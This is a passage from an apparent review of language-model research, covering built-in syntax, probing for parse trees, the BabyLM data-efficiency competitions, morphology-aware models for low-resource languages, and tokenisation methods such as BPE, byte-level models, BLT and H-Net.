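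The tree models also depend on a parser. Wang and colleagues used one trained on annotated news, and they had to run it on the whole training corpus and on the test questions. For their billion-parameter models they parsed web pages, which are unlike news, and they did not measure how much the parser's mistakes hurt the models. Sartran's experiment with wrong trees suggests that mistakes could matter, so a better parser might have widened the tree models' lead. Wang's study also covers only English, which has more annotated text than most languages.

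The models are also small, and GPT-3 had 175 times as many parameters in 2020. Wang and colleagues trained only one model of each design at each size, so they cannot say how much the grammar scores would vary between runs. They did not try restricted attention at a billion parameters. To predict what happens at the scale of leading models, we therefore have to extrapolate from a lead that had become small.

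### When examples are few

Grammar might still be worth supplying when a model has to learn a task from a few examples. Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024), in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, tested this with Google's T5, already pretrained on ordinary text. They used a parser to analyse 2.1 million English sentences and generated exercises from the parse trees. One exercise might be to turn "Mary saw a cat" into "a cat Mary saw", and another to put brackets around the object. T5 received the sentence and a description of the change, but not the tree, so it had to work out the structure.

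Lindemann and colleagues then gave the model only 100 examples of a new task. It turned active sentences into passive ones exactly right 57.9% of the time, against 40.2% for the original T5 and 45.0% for a version that had practised writing out parse trees. It also gained almost 20 percentage points on marking short phrases. Accuracy rose from 7.3% to 10.9% on rewriting a sentence to emphasise a particular adjective, but did not improve on emphasising a verb (3.4% against 3.5%).

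This method puts the grammar into the training examples and leaves the transformer's design almost unchanged, as Wang and colleagues did when they wrote brackets into the text. It needs a parser only during the extra training. The gains were large on tasks that resemble the exercises, and they came on top of whatever grammar T5 had already learned from plain text.

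## What networks learn about grammar unaided, and how much text it takes

Built-in grammar adds little if a network has already learned the same grammar from text alone. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that larger models do learn it, since their plain billion-parameter model matched the tree models on agreement. But a model might choose "are" over "is" by some shortcut, so a good score doesn't prove that it has anything like a parse tree. To check, researchers have examined the networks' internal states and designed tests on which the likely shortcuts fail.

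### Finding parse trees in a network's vectors

A transformer computes a new vector for each word at every layer. A probe is a small program that researchers train to extract some property from those vectors, such as whether a word is a noun, while keeping the network fixed.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees in ELMo and BERT, which had learned from raw text. Their trees link words directly instead of grouping them into phrases, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's plainer account, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Chef" is the subject of "was", so their distance is 1. "Store" is next to "was", but the path between them runs through "to", "ran" and "chef", so their distance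 is 4.

Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that one fixed grid of numbers, B, turns a network's vectors, h, into vectors whose squared distances match the tree:

tree distance between words i and j ≈ ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

As a toy example, suppose a network gives "was" the vector (0, 0, 5), "chef" (1, 0, −2) and "store" (1, 1.73, 4). The squared distance between "was" and "store" is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, and between "was" and "chef" it is 1 + 0 + 49 = 50, so "store" looks much closer to the verb. But the third number might record something unrelated to syntax. If B drops it, the squared distances become 1 between "was" and "chef", 4 between "was" and "store", and 3 between "chef" and "store", matching the distances in the tree.

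Hewitt and Manning adjusted B to fit the human-made trees of the Penn Treebank. For new sentences, they joined the words using the shortest links they could and counted how many of those links matched the human-made tree. A similar probe estimated each word's depth in the tree, which identifies the word at the top, usually the main verb.

| Vectors | Correct links | Top word found |
|---|---|---|
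| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors passed through an untrained LSTM | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first layer above the word vectors | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT (large version), layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

BERT scored 82.5%, against 59.8% for the untrained network, which is the right baseline because a probe can do fairly well on vectors that merely mix information from neighbouring words. The gain of about 23 points came from pretraining. The trees used only a small part of BERT's 1,024-dimensional vectors, since the probe did no better with more than 64 to 128 dimensions. They also contained errors. In one example the probe linked "the" directly to a verb, which no parser would do.

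Also in 2019, Ian Tenney and colleagues at Google compared BERT's layers. On average, their probes could extract parts of speech from the lowest layers, then syntactic links, then semantic roles, and finally which name a pronoun refers to. This is roughly the order of the programs in the old pipeline, though nobody designed BERT to follow it. The order could vary in individual sentences. In related tests, pretrained networks did much better than context-free word vectors on syntax, but their advantage was much smaller on meaning.

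### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe learns from human-made trees, so some of the grammar it finds might come from that training rather than from the network. Hewitt accepts that a probe can only show whether a network encodes a property in a form that the probe can extract. Results also depend on how the probe is trained. An equally small probe trained with the usual objective for parsers recovered 11 percentage points more of the English links from a multilingual version of BERT.

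Later in 2019 Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "chef" might always be a 7 and "store" always a 3, and trained a probe to predict the labels. The network can't have learned these random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Large probes memorised the labels well and linear ones much less well, which makes results from simple probes more convincing.

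Even a well-controlled probe might find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, researchers have to change the network's internal state and see how its predictions change. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse it became at filling in missing words. How easily a probe could extract a property was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on it. In the same year Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues altered the part of BERT's vectors that marks whether a word is inside a relative clause, such as "who ran to the store". BERT's choice of verb form then changed as English grammar would predict.

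Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald extended this work in 2025 to sentences like "What did the chef buy?", in which "what" is the object of a verb that comes later. They copied parts of a model's internal state from one sentence into another and found that models use similar mechanisms for questions, relative clauses and other constructions of this kind. Most linguists also analyse these constructions together.

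There is also some evidence that these models don't closely follow linguists' syntax trees when they predict words. If a model relied mainly on the links in those trees, linked words should help it most to predict each other. In several pretrained models, the pairs that helped most matched linguists' links slightly less often than pairs of neighbouring words did. These networks most likely encode a good deal of syntax and use some of it, alongside cruder information about which words tend to occur near each other.

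### Learning a rule from ambiguous examples

Another approach is to train a network on examples that fit two rules and see which one it learns. English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) uses invented sentences like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A learner could conclude that the first auxiliary moves or that the main clause's auxiliary moves, and both rules give the right answer here.

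They give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

- Main-clause rule: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"
- First-auxiliary rule: "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

In the question-formation test, a network trains only on questions that fit both the main-clause rule, which is based on structure, and a rule based on word order. It then has to form questions that fit only the main-clause rule. A score near 100% means that it has learned the main-clause rule, and a score near 0% means that it has learned the word-order rule.

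Small networks have given mixed results. In 2020 Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that networks built to follow parse trees consistently learned the main-clause rule, while standard recurrent networks did not. Transformers also seemed to prefer a rule based on word order. In 2023 Shikhar Murty and colleagues, who also designed the pushdown layers, found that some transformers switched to the main-clause rule long after they had mastered the training examples, which showed that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. The following year Kabir Ahuja and colleagues found that this happened only if the network was learning to predict the whole text, as a language model does.

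In 2022, Aaron Mueller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ordinary text were more likely to adopt the main-clause rule when given the ambiguous questions. Mueller and Tal Linzen later found that this preference developed more readily when pretraining began with simpler language, such as speech to children. In Ginn's tests on verb agreement, however, pretraining did not reliably make ordinary transformers prefer the structural rule.

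Qin and colleagues suspected that the training text explained much of this variation. They trained small transformers with a vocabulary of 72 words, repeating each experiment from 50 random starting points. Alongside the ambiguous questions, the networks had to copy statements. A statement such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" has a clause in the middle of the main one, which is called centre embedding. When none of the copied statements had this form, all 50 networks failed to learn the main-clause rule. When all the statements had it, the networks strongly favoured the rule. Qin and colleagues think this is because the nearest noun is then a poor guide to the verb.

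When the training text was mixed, all the networks answered familiar types of question perfectly, but on the new type some runs ended at 100% accuracy and others at 0%, and some swung back and forth during training. The results also depended on how many different tree shapes the copied statements had. With fewer than five, the networks memorised the shapes. With between five and twenty, training was unstable, and with at least fifty the networks settled on the main-clause rule.

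The same transformer can therefore learn either rule, depending on the text and sometimes on its random starting point. In McCoy's experiments, building in a tree made networks more likely to learn the main-clause rule. But a large corpus of ordinary text contains huge numbers of varied sentences with centre embedding, which may be why large plain models learn agreement without help. The experiment used artificial sentences, however, and Qin and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to larger models.

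### A child's words and a model's

Even if a plain network can learn grammar, it might need far more text than a person does. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. BERT trained on more than 3 billion words, more than anyone hears in a lifetime, and Meta's Llama 2 (2023) trained on 2 trillion tokens. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need about 200,000 years to hear as much text as the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla.

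The comparison is partly unfair to the models, because children also see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak. Children may also be born with biases that help them learn language, though researchers have long disputed whether these are specific to language. But the gap is large enough to suggest that something other than more text could improve language models. If built-in linguistic knowledge can do this, it should help most when a model is trained on only as many words as a child encounters.

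### The BabyLM competitions

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests this fairly directly. Entrants train a language model on up to 100 million words in the main track, Strict, or 10 million in Strict-Small. The organisers then score it on BLiMP's pairs of sentences and on tasks that require understanding. In 2023 more than half of the text they supplied was transcribed or scripted speech, including film subtitles and conversations with children. A third track, Loose, also let entrants use other material, such as images and music.

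In the first round, 31 teams submitted 162 models. The organisers added a test of whether a network trained on ambiguous examples learns a linguistic feature or a surface one. Suppose "The big dog barked" is labelled 1 and "A dog barked" is labelled 0. The label could mark an adjective or the word "the", and the network's label for "A big dog barked" shows which it has learned. Scores run from −1, for a network that always goes by the surface feature, to 1, for one that always goes by the linguistic one. Earlier work had found that ordinary models needed over a billion words of pretraining to score above zero.

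| Model | Training text | BLiMP | Preference for linguistic features | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT (winner, Strict) | 100 million words | 85% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Best baseline, Strict | 100 million words | 75% | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| ELC-BERT (winner, Strict-Small) | 10 million words | 80% | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Best baseline, Strict-Small | 10 million words | 63% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

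A small model trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters matched Llama 2 on grammar. Its higher overall score is less impressive, because the organisers gave the small models extra training on the understanding tasks, while Llama 2 saw only a few examples in its prompt. They also removed test questions containing words that were rare in the competition's text. The grammar result, from BLiMP, is stronger evidence because neither model had extra training for that test.

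ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won without any rules of grammar. It is based on LTG-BERT, a transformer that combines several earlier improvements, such as handling a word's position separately from its content, but each layer receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all the layers below. It also used a lot of computation. The Strict model went through its text more than 450 times and the Strict-Small model more than 2,000 times, so ELC-BERT processed about as many examples as BERT had, from a corpus about 3% as large. The winner of the Loose track, Contextualizer, made 40 versions of its training text by joining passages in new combinations, which worked better than repeating the same text 40 times.

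The organisers observed that hundreds of passes over the same text were unrealistic for a child and unaffordable for small laboratories. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports 31 submissions. A winning model learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words, and models that used more computation again tended to score higher. Sutton's argument about computation therefore holds to some extent even when the amount of text is fixed.

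In 2025 the organisers limited the number of words a model could process, counting repetitions, to 1 billion in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that computation was only weakly related to scores in both tracks that year. A diffusion model won on language tasks in Strict with 58.4, but the organisers had retrained the 2024 winner's design under the new limit, and its best version scored 63.0. In Strict-Small, a model trained on the words that were hardest for it to predict scored 58.3, against 57.3 for the 2024 design.

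Many entrants tried to imitate how children learn by giving the model easy material first, an approach called curriculum learning. It was the most popular approach in 2023, when 13 teams ordered sentences by length, by how common their words were or by grammatical complexity. Most found no consistent benefit. One team tested a wide range of orderings with careful controls, and none brought widespread improvement. Curriculum learning was again the most common approach in 2025, and again the best results came from changes to the architecture or the training objective.

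A few teams built in linguistic knowledge more directly. One used a network that encourages tree-shaped analyses, and another started from word vectors produced by a program for discovering grammar, but neither won. A smaller change did help one team, which chose the words to hide during training according to the grammatical phenomena that BLiMP tests and improved on some of those phenomena.

These results count against the idea that grammar is what small models lack, though not decisively. The Strict tracks excluded parsers trained on outside annotation, and relatively few teams tried tree-based designs. A team with a few months and a modest budget may also fail to make a good idea work. The Loose track allowed a parser if its training text counted towards the word limit, but only eight teams entered that track in 2023, and most of its models did worse than those in Strict-Small.

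The fourth round, in 2026, kept the same limits on text and exposure, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on a Strict-Small entry. BabyLM (2026) describes a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million tokens in total. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) tested the order of training text on that track. One model trained on 40 million tokens of Dutch and then on 20 million of each language, as if Dutch were its mother tongue. The other trained on the same text, shuffled together, and scored higher on average across the three languages.

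Speech to children does not seem to be especially good training material either. A 2021 study of English found that models learned more from it than from the same amount of text for adults. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison against Wikipedia in English, French and German, with two training objectives and three tests of grammar, and found no consistent advantage.

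Small models have weaknesses that BLiMP doesn't reveal. GPT-2-style models trained on 10 to 100 million words learn only part of the pattern in "What did the chef buy?" and often fail to extend it from one construction to another. In 2025 the organisers found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the mechanism behind this ability develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Models trained on 100 million words are also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation. On present evidence, a model can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but it needs more text to do most of what people want from a language model.

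### Languages with little text

Developers can usually improve an English model's grammar by adding more text, but many languages have little text to add. In *BabyBabelLM*, Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2026) collected training text in 45 languages, of the kind a child might encounter, aiming for the equivalent of 100 million English words in each. They also trained a baseline model for every language. These datasets and models make it easier to test whether a built-in linguistic assumption reduces how much text a model needs in languages other than English.

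Researchers can give a network assumptions about structure, without knowing anything about a particular language, by training it first on other structured material. Beinborn (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, tried music, artificial grammars and cellular automata, which are patterns that develop step by step under simple rules. Networks trained this way later predicted language better than networks that started from random numbers. But they did not do consistently better on linguistic tests, and additional text in a human language helped more.

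A model can do better when it is given specific knowledge of a language. In Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, a single verb can include markers for its subject, tense and object. A model that splits words into common strings of letters often cuts across these parts, and when there is little text, many of the resulting forms appear only a few times. In 2022 Antoine Nzeyimana and Andre Niyongabo Rubungo built KinyaBERT, which uses a hand-made analyser to break each word into its stem and affixes. A small transformer combines the parts into a vector for the word, and a larger one then processes the sentence as BERT would. KinyaBERT beat strong baselines by 2% at finding names and by an average of 4.3% on a machine-translated Kinyarwanda version of GLUE.

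Feeding the analyser's output into an ordinary BERT as a longer string of tokens was less effective, so the benefit depended on how Nzeyimana and Rubungo supplied the knowledge, as it did when Wang and colleagues varied their brackets. KinyaBERT's assumption also had two advantages over a full parse tree. The parts of a word are less ambiguous than the structure of a sentence, and the analyser leaves the network to learn everything above the level of the word. The syntax exercises that Lindemann and colleagues gave T5 also helped on several tasks with only 100 examples.

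Linguistic assumptions therefore still help when text or examples are scarce and an accurate analysis already exists. Those two conditions don't often occur together, because people have to write an analyser or annotate sentences to train one, and many of the languages with the least text have no analyser.

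## Tokenisation: a hand-designed step that remains

Most language models use a tokeniser, a separate program that cuts text into tokens before the network processes it. KinyaBERT's tokens came from a hand-made analysis of Kinyarwanda words, but most tokenisers rely on counts of how often character sequences occur. The tokeniser remained when neural networks replaced the taggers and parsers of the old pipeline. Developers build it before they train the network, and training doesn't change the token boundaries.

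### Why models read tokens and not letters

Computers store text as bytes, each with 256 possible values. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, while a Chinese or Hindi character usually takes three. A model that read bytes would need a vocabulary of only 256 units to cover every language, but a transformer spends about as much computation on a one-letter unit as on a whole word. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni et al., 2026) calculates that, in models of about a billion parameters, processing a token takes 8.2 billion operations, while processing the 4.5 bytes it typically covers takes 39.7 billion, nearly five times as many.

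A fixed list of whole words always leaves some out. One translation network could not write the surname Hackenberg for this reason. According to *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026), many inflected forms in Turkish fall outside such a list, and the model receives the same "unknown" marker for all of them.

### Byte-pair encoding by hand

The usual compromise is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) trace BPE to a 1994 data-compression algorithm that the translation researchers Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted in 2016.

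In a small corpus, "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. At first every letter is a separate symbol. The pair "e s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest", and so does "s t". The pair "w e" occurs eight times, and "l o" and "o w" seven times each. In this example, ties go to the pair that comes first.

| Merge | Pair | Count | Corpus afterwards |
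|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

The vocabulary has grown from 10 letters to 14 symbols, and the corpus has shrunk from 79 symbols to 47. The tokeniser splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. "Lowest" never occurred in the corpus, but the tokeniser splits it into "low" and "est", as a linguist would.

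That is partly luck. The same merges split "west" into "w" and "est", and "nest" into "n" and "est". Three pairs tie for the fifth merge, with six occurrences each. Merging one of them, "w" and "est", would create the token "west" inside "newest".

### Compression and linguistic assumptions

The merging rule is a compression method. It assumes only that frequent sequences should have their own symbols, and it would work equally well on computer code.

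The linguistic assumptions are in the steps around merging. Most tokenisers first split text into words, numbers and punctuation marks, and no merge can cross these boundaries. The example did this too, by starting from a list of words. The rule suits English but not Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. A recent variant, SuperBPE, lets later merges cross spaces, so a common phrase can become one token. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) report in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* that this raises the average length of an English token from 4.57 bytes to 6.16.

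Developers also choose the vocabulary's size and the corpus it is built from, and they fix the vocabulary before training the model. If the corpus is mostly English, the tokens will be long for English and short for everything else. Still, a BPE vocabulary is more like a trigram model's table than a grammar, because its entries come from counts.

### Spelling, arithmetic and the price of other languages

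A network that receives "low" as one token gets a single number, which doesn't show that the word has three letters. According to the studies that Schaeffer and Koyejo review, models still learn how their tokens are spelled but fail at many tasks that involve rearranging or editing letters.

The way a tokeniser groups digits also affects accuracy in arithmetic. One that takes digits in threes from the left splits 1234 into "123" and "4" but keeps 567 as one token. To add the two numbers, the model has to line up the 4, a separate token, with the 7 in "567".

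The same content can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in some languages as in others, and companies usually charge for models by the token. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) prices 100,000 customer chats on OpenAI's GPT-4o at 56,600 rupees in English and 72,600 in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, which is 28% more. With a model from Sarvam, an Indian developer, Hinglish costs about 19% more. Even Sarvam's best tokeniser divides only 27% of Hindi words and 15% of Marathi words exactly into their morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words.

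Languages that build long words from many morphemes fare worst. *VerChol* (2026) gives the example of the Turkish word "anlayabildiklerimizden", which means "from the things we were able to understand" and has six morphemes. BPE often splits such words in the middle of a morpheme, as it does with Kinyarwanda verbs. VerChol's tokeniser is built from grammar rules instead, which someone must write for each language.

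### Reading bytes directly

In 2021 Linting Xue and colleagues at Google built ByT5, a transformer that takes bytes as input. It can process text in any language and handles misspellings and other noise better than token models. But it must process many more positions for the same text.

Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, measured whether this handicap shrinks with scale. Perplexity per token can't compare models that use different tokens, so they used bits per byte:

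bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

Byte models needed 7.9 times as much computation as BPE models to reach 1.0 bits per byte (lower is better), but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8. Lee and colleagues project that the two will perform equally well at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly six times the largest amount they used.

The byte models seem to learn something like tokens on their own. Their predictions are usually less certain at the first byte of a BPE token than at later bytes. Given a random byte that starts a token and a random byte that doesn't, the model is more uncertain about the byte that starts a token in about 83% of cases.

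So computation can replace the tokeniser, as Sutton would expect, at least for models that write from left to right. For text diffusion models, parity is projected to take about 30,000 times as much computation. Task scores were also less encouraging than bits per byte. With equal computation, the left-to-right byte model averaged 41.7% on seven tests, against 46.2% for the BPE model.

Marathe and colleagues trained models on up to a trillion bytes and found that token models did better at first but then levelled off, while byte models kept improving. From fitted curves, they estimated that average scores on six tests would eventually reach 51.2% for byte models and 46.0% for token models. But they kept the network size fixed. A developer with more computation could give a token model more parameters as well as more text, which might avoid the levelling off. The result is therefore most relevant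 to small models trained for a very long time.

### Cutting where the next byte is hard to predict

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, reads bytes but does most of its work on groups of them. A small byte-level model, trained separately, first estimates how uncertain the next byte is:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

After "New Yor", "k" might have a probability of 0.99, which gives an entropy of about 0.08 bits. After "New York" and a space, 16 letters might be equally likely, which gives an entropy of 4 bits. If the threshold is 2 bits, BLT starts a new group there. A small encoder turns each group into one vector, a large transformer processes the vectors, and a small decoder converts the results back into bytes. Most of the computation therefore goes where prediction is difficult.

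Raising the threshold makes the groups longer, so researchers can use BLT to look for the best unit size. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 versions and found that the best size for English fell from 3.69 bytes at 10^20 operations to 3.33 at 2 × 10^21. They saw the same trend with ordinary tokenisers. With the least computation, the full BPE vocabulary gave the best predictions, but with the most, a version with 90% of the vocabulary disabled was slightly better.

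The trend agrees with the bitter lesson, but it is unknown how far it will continue. Under the formula fitted to BLT, the best unit would shrink to a single byte at around 10^36 operations, while under the formula for ordinary tokenisers it would do so at around 6 × 10^24. These estimates come from the same paper but differ by eleven orders of magnitude, so neither is much use as a forecast.

The best size also depends on the language. At the same budget, it was 3.7 bytes for English, 5.7 for Russian and 8.1 for Hindi. Part of the difference comes from how computers store text, since the best size for English rose to 7.0 bytes when a dummy byte was inserted between every two real ones. By this measure, popular tokenisers split English into pieces that are too large, and Hindi and Vietnamese into pieces that are too small.

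### How H-Net learns where to cut

BLT's rule for cutting still comes from outside the main model. H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, present partly as an application of the bitter lesson, learns where to cut while it learns to predict text. It works like this:

1. A small encoder reads the bytes from left to right and produces a vector for each. Because it keeps a running summary, the vector also carries information about earlier bytes.
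2. A router compares each byte's vector with the previous one. Two learned transformations give vectors q and k, and the probability of a cut is p = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity of q and the previous k). The similarity is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. Within "new" it might be 0.8, so p is 0.1 and there is no cut. At the following space it might be −0.4, so p is 0.7. The router cuts wherever p is at least 0.5.
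3. H-Net keeps the vectors at the cuts and drops the others.
4. The main network, usually a transformer with most of the parameters, processes the vectors that remain.
5. H-Net blends each result with the one before it, according to the router's confidence P: blended result = P × new result + (1 − P) × previous blended result. If P is 0.6, the new value is 10 and the previous one is 5, the blend is 8.
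6. Each blended vector is copied to every byte up to the next cut. A small decoder combines it with the encoder's vector for that byte and predicts the next byte.

Training adjusts the router in small steps, but a cut either happens or doesn't, so a small change in p usually leaves the cuts where they were. The blending in step 5 makes the output change gradually with the router's confidence, so training can adjust the router in the right direction.

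The network could still keep every byte, which would save no computation, or keep too few. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

penalty = N/(N − 1) × [(N − 1) × F × G + (1 − F) × (1 − G)]

F is the share of bytes kept, G is the average of p, and N is the target number of bytes per chunk. With a target of 6, the penalty is 1 when F and G are both 1/6, and 6 when the network keeps every byte. The penalty is multiplied by 0.03 in training, so the network can miss the target if that improves prediction. With this target, the chunks averaged about 4.8 bytes, close to the 4.6 of GPT-2's tokeniser.

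The main network can itself be an H-Net, which groups the chunks into larger ones.

### H-Net's results at matched computation

Hwang and colleagues trained each model on the same 100 billion tokens' worth of educational web pages, with nearly equal computation per byte. These are the results for the smaller of two sizes:

| Model | Where it cuts | Bits per byte | Average on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
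| Transformer | GPT-2's tokeniser | 0.756 | 53.3% |
| Byte transformer | After every byte | 0.859 | 44.1% |
| H-Net variant | After every six bytes | 0.780 | 51.6% |
| H-Net variant | At spaces and similar characters | 0.755 | 53.4% |
| H-Net, one level | Learned | 0.755 | 53.6% |
| H-Net, two levels | Learned | 0.743 | 55.5% |

The two-level H-Net matched the average score of a tokenised transformer that used about 60% more computation. At the larger size, it started behind the tokenised model, overtook it after 30 billion bytes of text, and then widened its lead.

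On English, though, learning where to split the text helped little by itself. A model that simply split at spaces did as well as the one-level H-Net, and slightly better at the larger size (57.1% against 56.2%). The clear gain came from adding a second level, but the main comparison didn't include a two-level model whose first level split at spaces.

The human rule of cutting at spaces did worse than learned cuts where spaces are a poor guide. In Chinese, the two-level H-Net reached 0.703 bits per byte, compared with 0.740 for a transformer using Llama 3's tokeniser and 0.748 for a model that cut at spaces. The learned cuts and the rule tied on computer code, which is full of spaces and line breaks. On human DNA, which has no spaces or words, H-Nets needed about 3.6 times less data than models that read one base at a time.

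The boundaries help explain the pattern. The one-level H-Net learned to cut mostly at spaces. The two-level version first cuts at spaces and after the opening letters of words, then joins the pieces into units like "the backbone" and "such as". When Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces from a passage, H-Net often still cut between words.

H-Net has its own built-in assumptions, but they are about compression rather than words. They include the target size and the idea that a boundary is a place where neighbouring vectors differ.

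### Successors, and languages with complex words

Researchers have since tried to improve on the fixed target. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, raise it from 5 to 6.5 during training, so that the network learns on short chunks before longer ones. They report steadier training and better task scores than with a fixed target, though people still have to choose both numbers. *SOMBRERO* (2026) offers a way to measure and steer where such models split the text.

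*H-Net++* (2025) adapts the design to languages with complex word forms, especially Persian, where writers often use an invisible character instead of a space inside a word. Its evidence is limited because, as Dang and colleagues point out, the training text came to only 1.4 billion tokens.

Learned token boundaries don't always move closer to morpheme boundaries during training. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) tracks a different model of this type as it trains. The model's units matched morphemes better in Hebrew and Hindi than in languages such as Tamil, which string many morphemes together. It divided one Tamil word correctly after 450 training steps but had settled on a wrong division by step 7,150. The correct division was evidently not the most useful one for predicting text. This weakens the case for rule-based tokenisers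 like VerChol, though correct morphemes may still help when text is scarce, as they did in KinyaBERT.

Other researchers convert existing token models into byte models, which takes less computation than training from scratch. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) does this with H-Net's design. Another method, Bolmo, trains a boundary predictor to imitate the original tokeniser. Kim (2026), in *The Right Byte First*, examined a Chinese model, Qwen3, that researchers had converted in this way. In each of 18 languages, the converted model kept at least 97% of the cuts that the original tokeniser had made within the text.

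Kim shows that byte encodings also reflect human decisions. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, a Hindi vowel sign that belongs to the previous letter and a consonant that starts a new one can begin with the same byte. A predictor that looks only one byte ahead can't tell them apart. Across 17 languages, mostly of South and Southeast Asia, small predictors misjudged 8.76% of such boundaries with UTF-8, and 0.06% with an encoding that puts the more informative byte first. Reversing the bytes in that encoding raised the error to 8.62%, so the improvement came from their order.

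### Bits per byte and its critics

Many researchers treat bits per byte as neutral between tokenisers. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this on models that had learned nothing and gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Their score is the number of tokens per byte multiplied by the bits per token, and on English web text it varies greatly:

| Vocabulary | Tokens per byte | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
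|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (single bytes) | 1 | 8 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 0.222 | 14.6 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.197 | 20 | 3.93 |

A larger vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens but gives the model more options for each, and the two effects don't cancel. The untrained model with 24,114 tokens does far better than the untrained byte model because its vocabulary already contains common English sequences. By comparison, H-Net's lead over the tokenised transformer was 0.013.

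This doesn't undermine H-Net's lead, because the head start favours the tokenised model and training may remove most of it. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can avoid the problem entirely. Untrained models with different tokenisers make different predictions, so a measure that always scores the true probabilities best, and gives equal predictions equal scores, can't give all these models the same score.

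Their second objection is more damaging. Suppose a test question has one right and one wrong answer. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the wrong one 0.05, while model B gives them 0.40 and 0.50. A needs 3.3 bits to encode the right answer and B only 1.3, but A ranks the right answer first and B doesn't. B needs fewer bits because it gives the two answers a combined probability of 0.90, compared with 0.15 for A. In 49 released models, most of the difference that changing the tokeniser made to bits per byte came from this combined probability, which doesn't affect accuracy.

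Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenisers. The correlation between bits per byte and task scores was +0.02 on the grammar test BLiMP and −0.30 on school mathematics problems, where −1 would mean that lower bits per byte always went with a higher score. Scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between versions as between repeated runs of the same version, so noise explains part of the weak correlation. But Marathe and colleagues found the same mismatch among models that differed more. At one budget, an ordinary token model had the worst bits per byte of six models but better task scores than all four byte models.

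Lee's projected parity rests on bits per byte alone, so it is weak evidence of usefulness. H-Net's result is stronger evidence because the two-level version improved on both measures.

### Tokenisers in late 2026

Most current open models still use BPE on bytes, or a similar tokeniser that falls back on bytes for unfamiliar text. Vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Google's Gemma 3. Limisiewicz's results instead suggest using shorter units in large training runs. However, longer tokens make a finished model cheaper to run, and a company with many users pays to run it every day.

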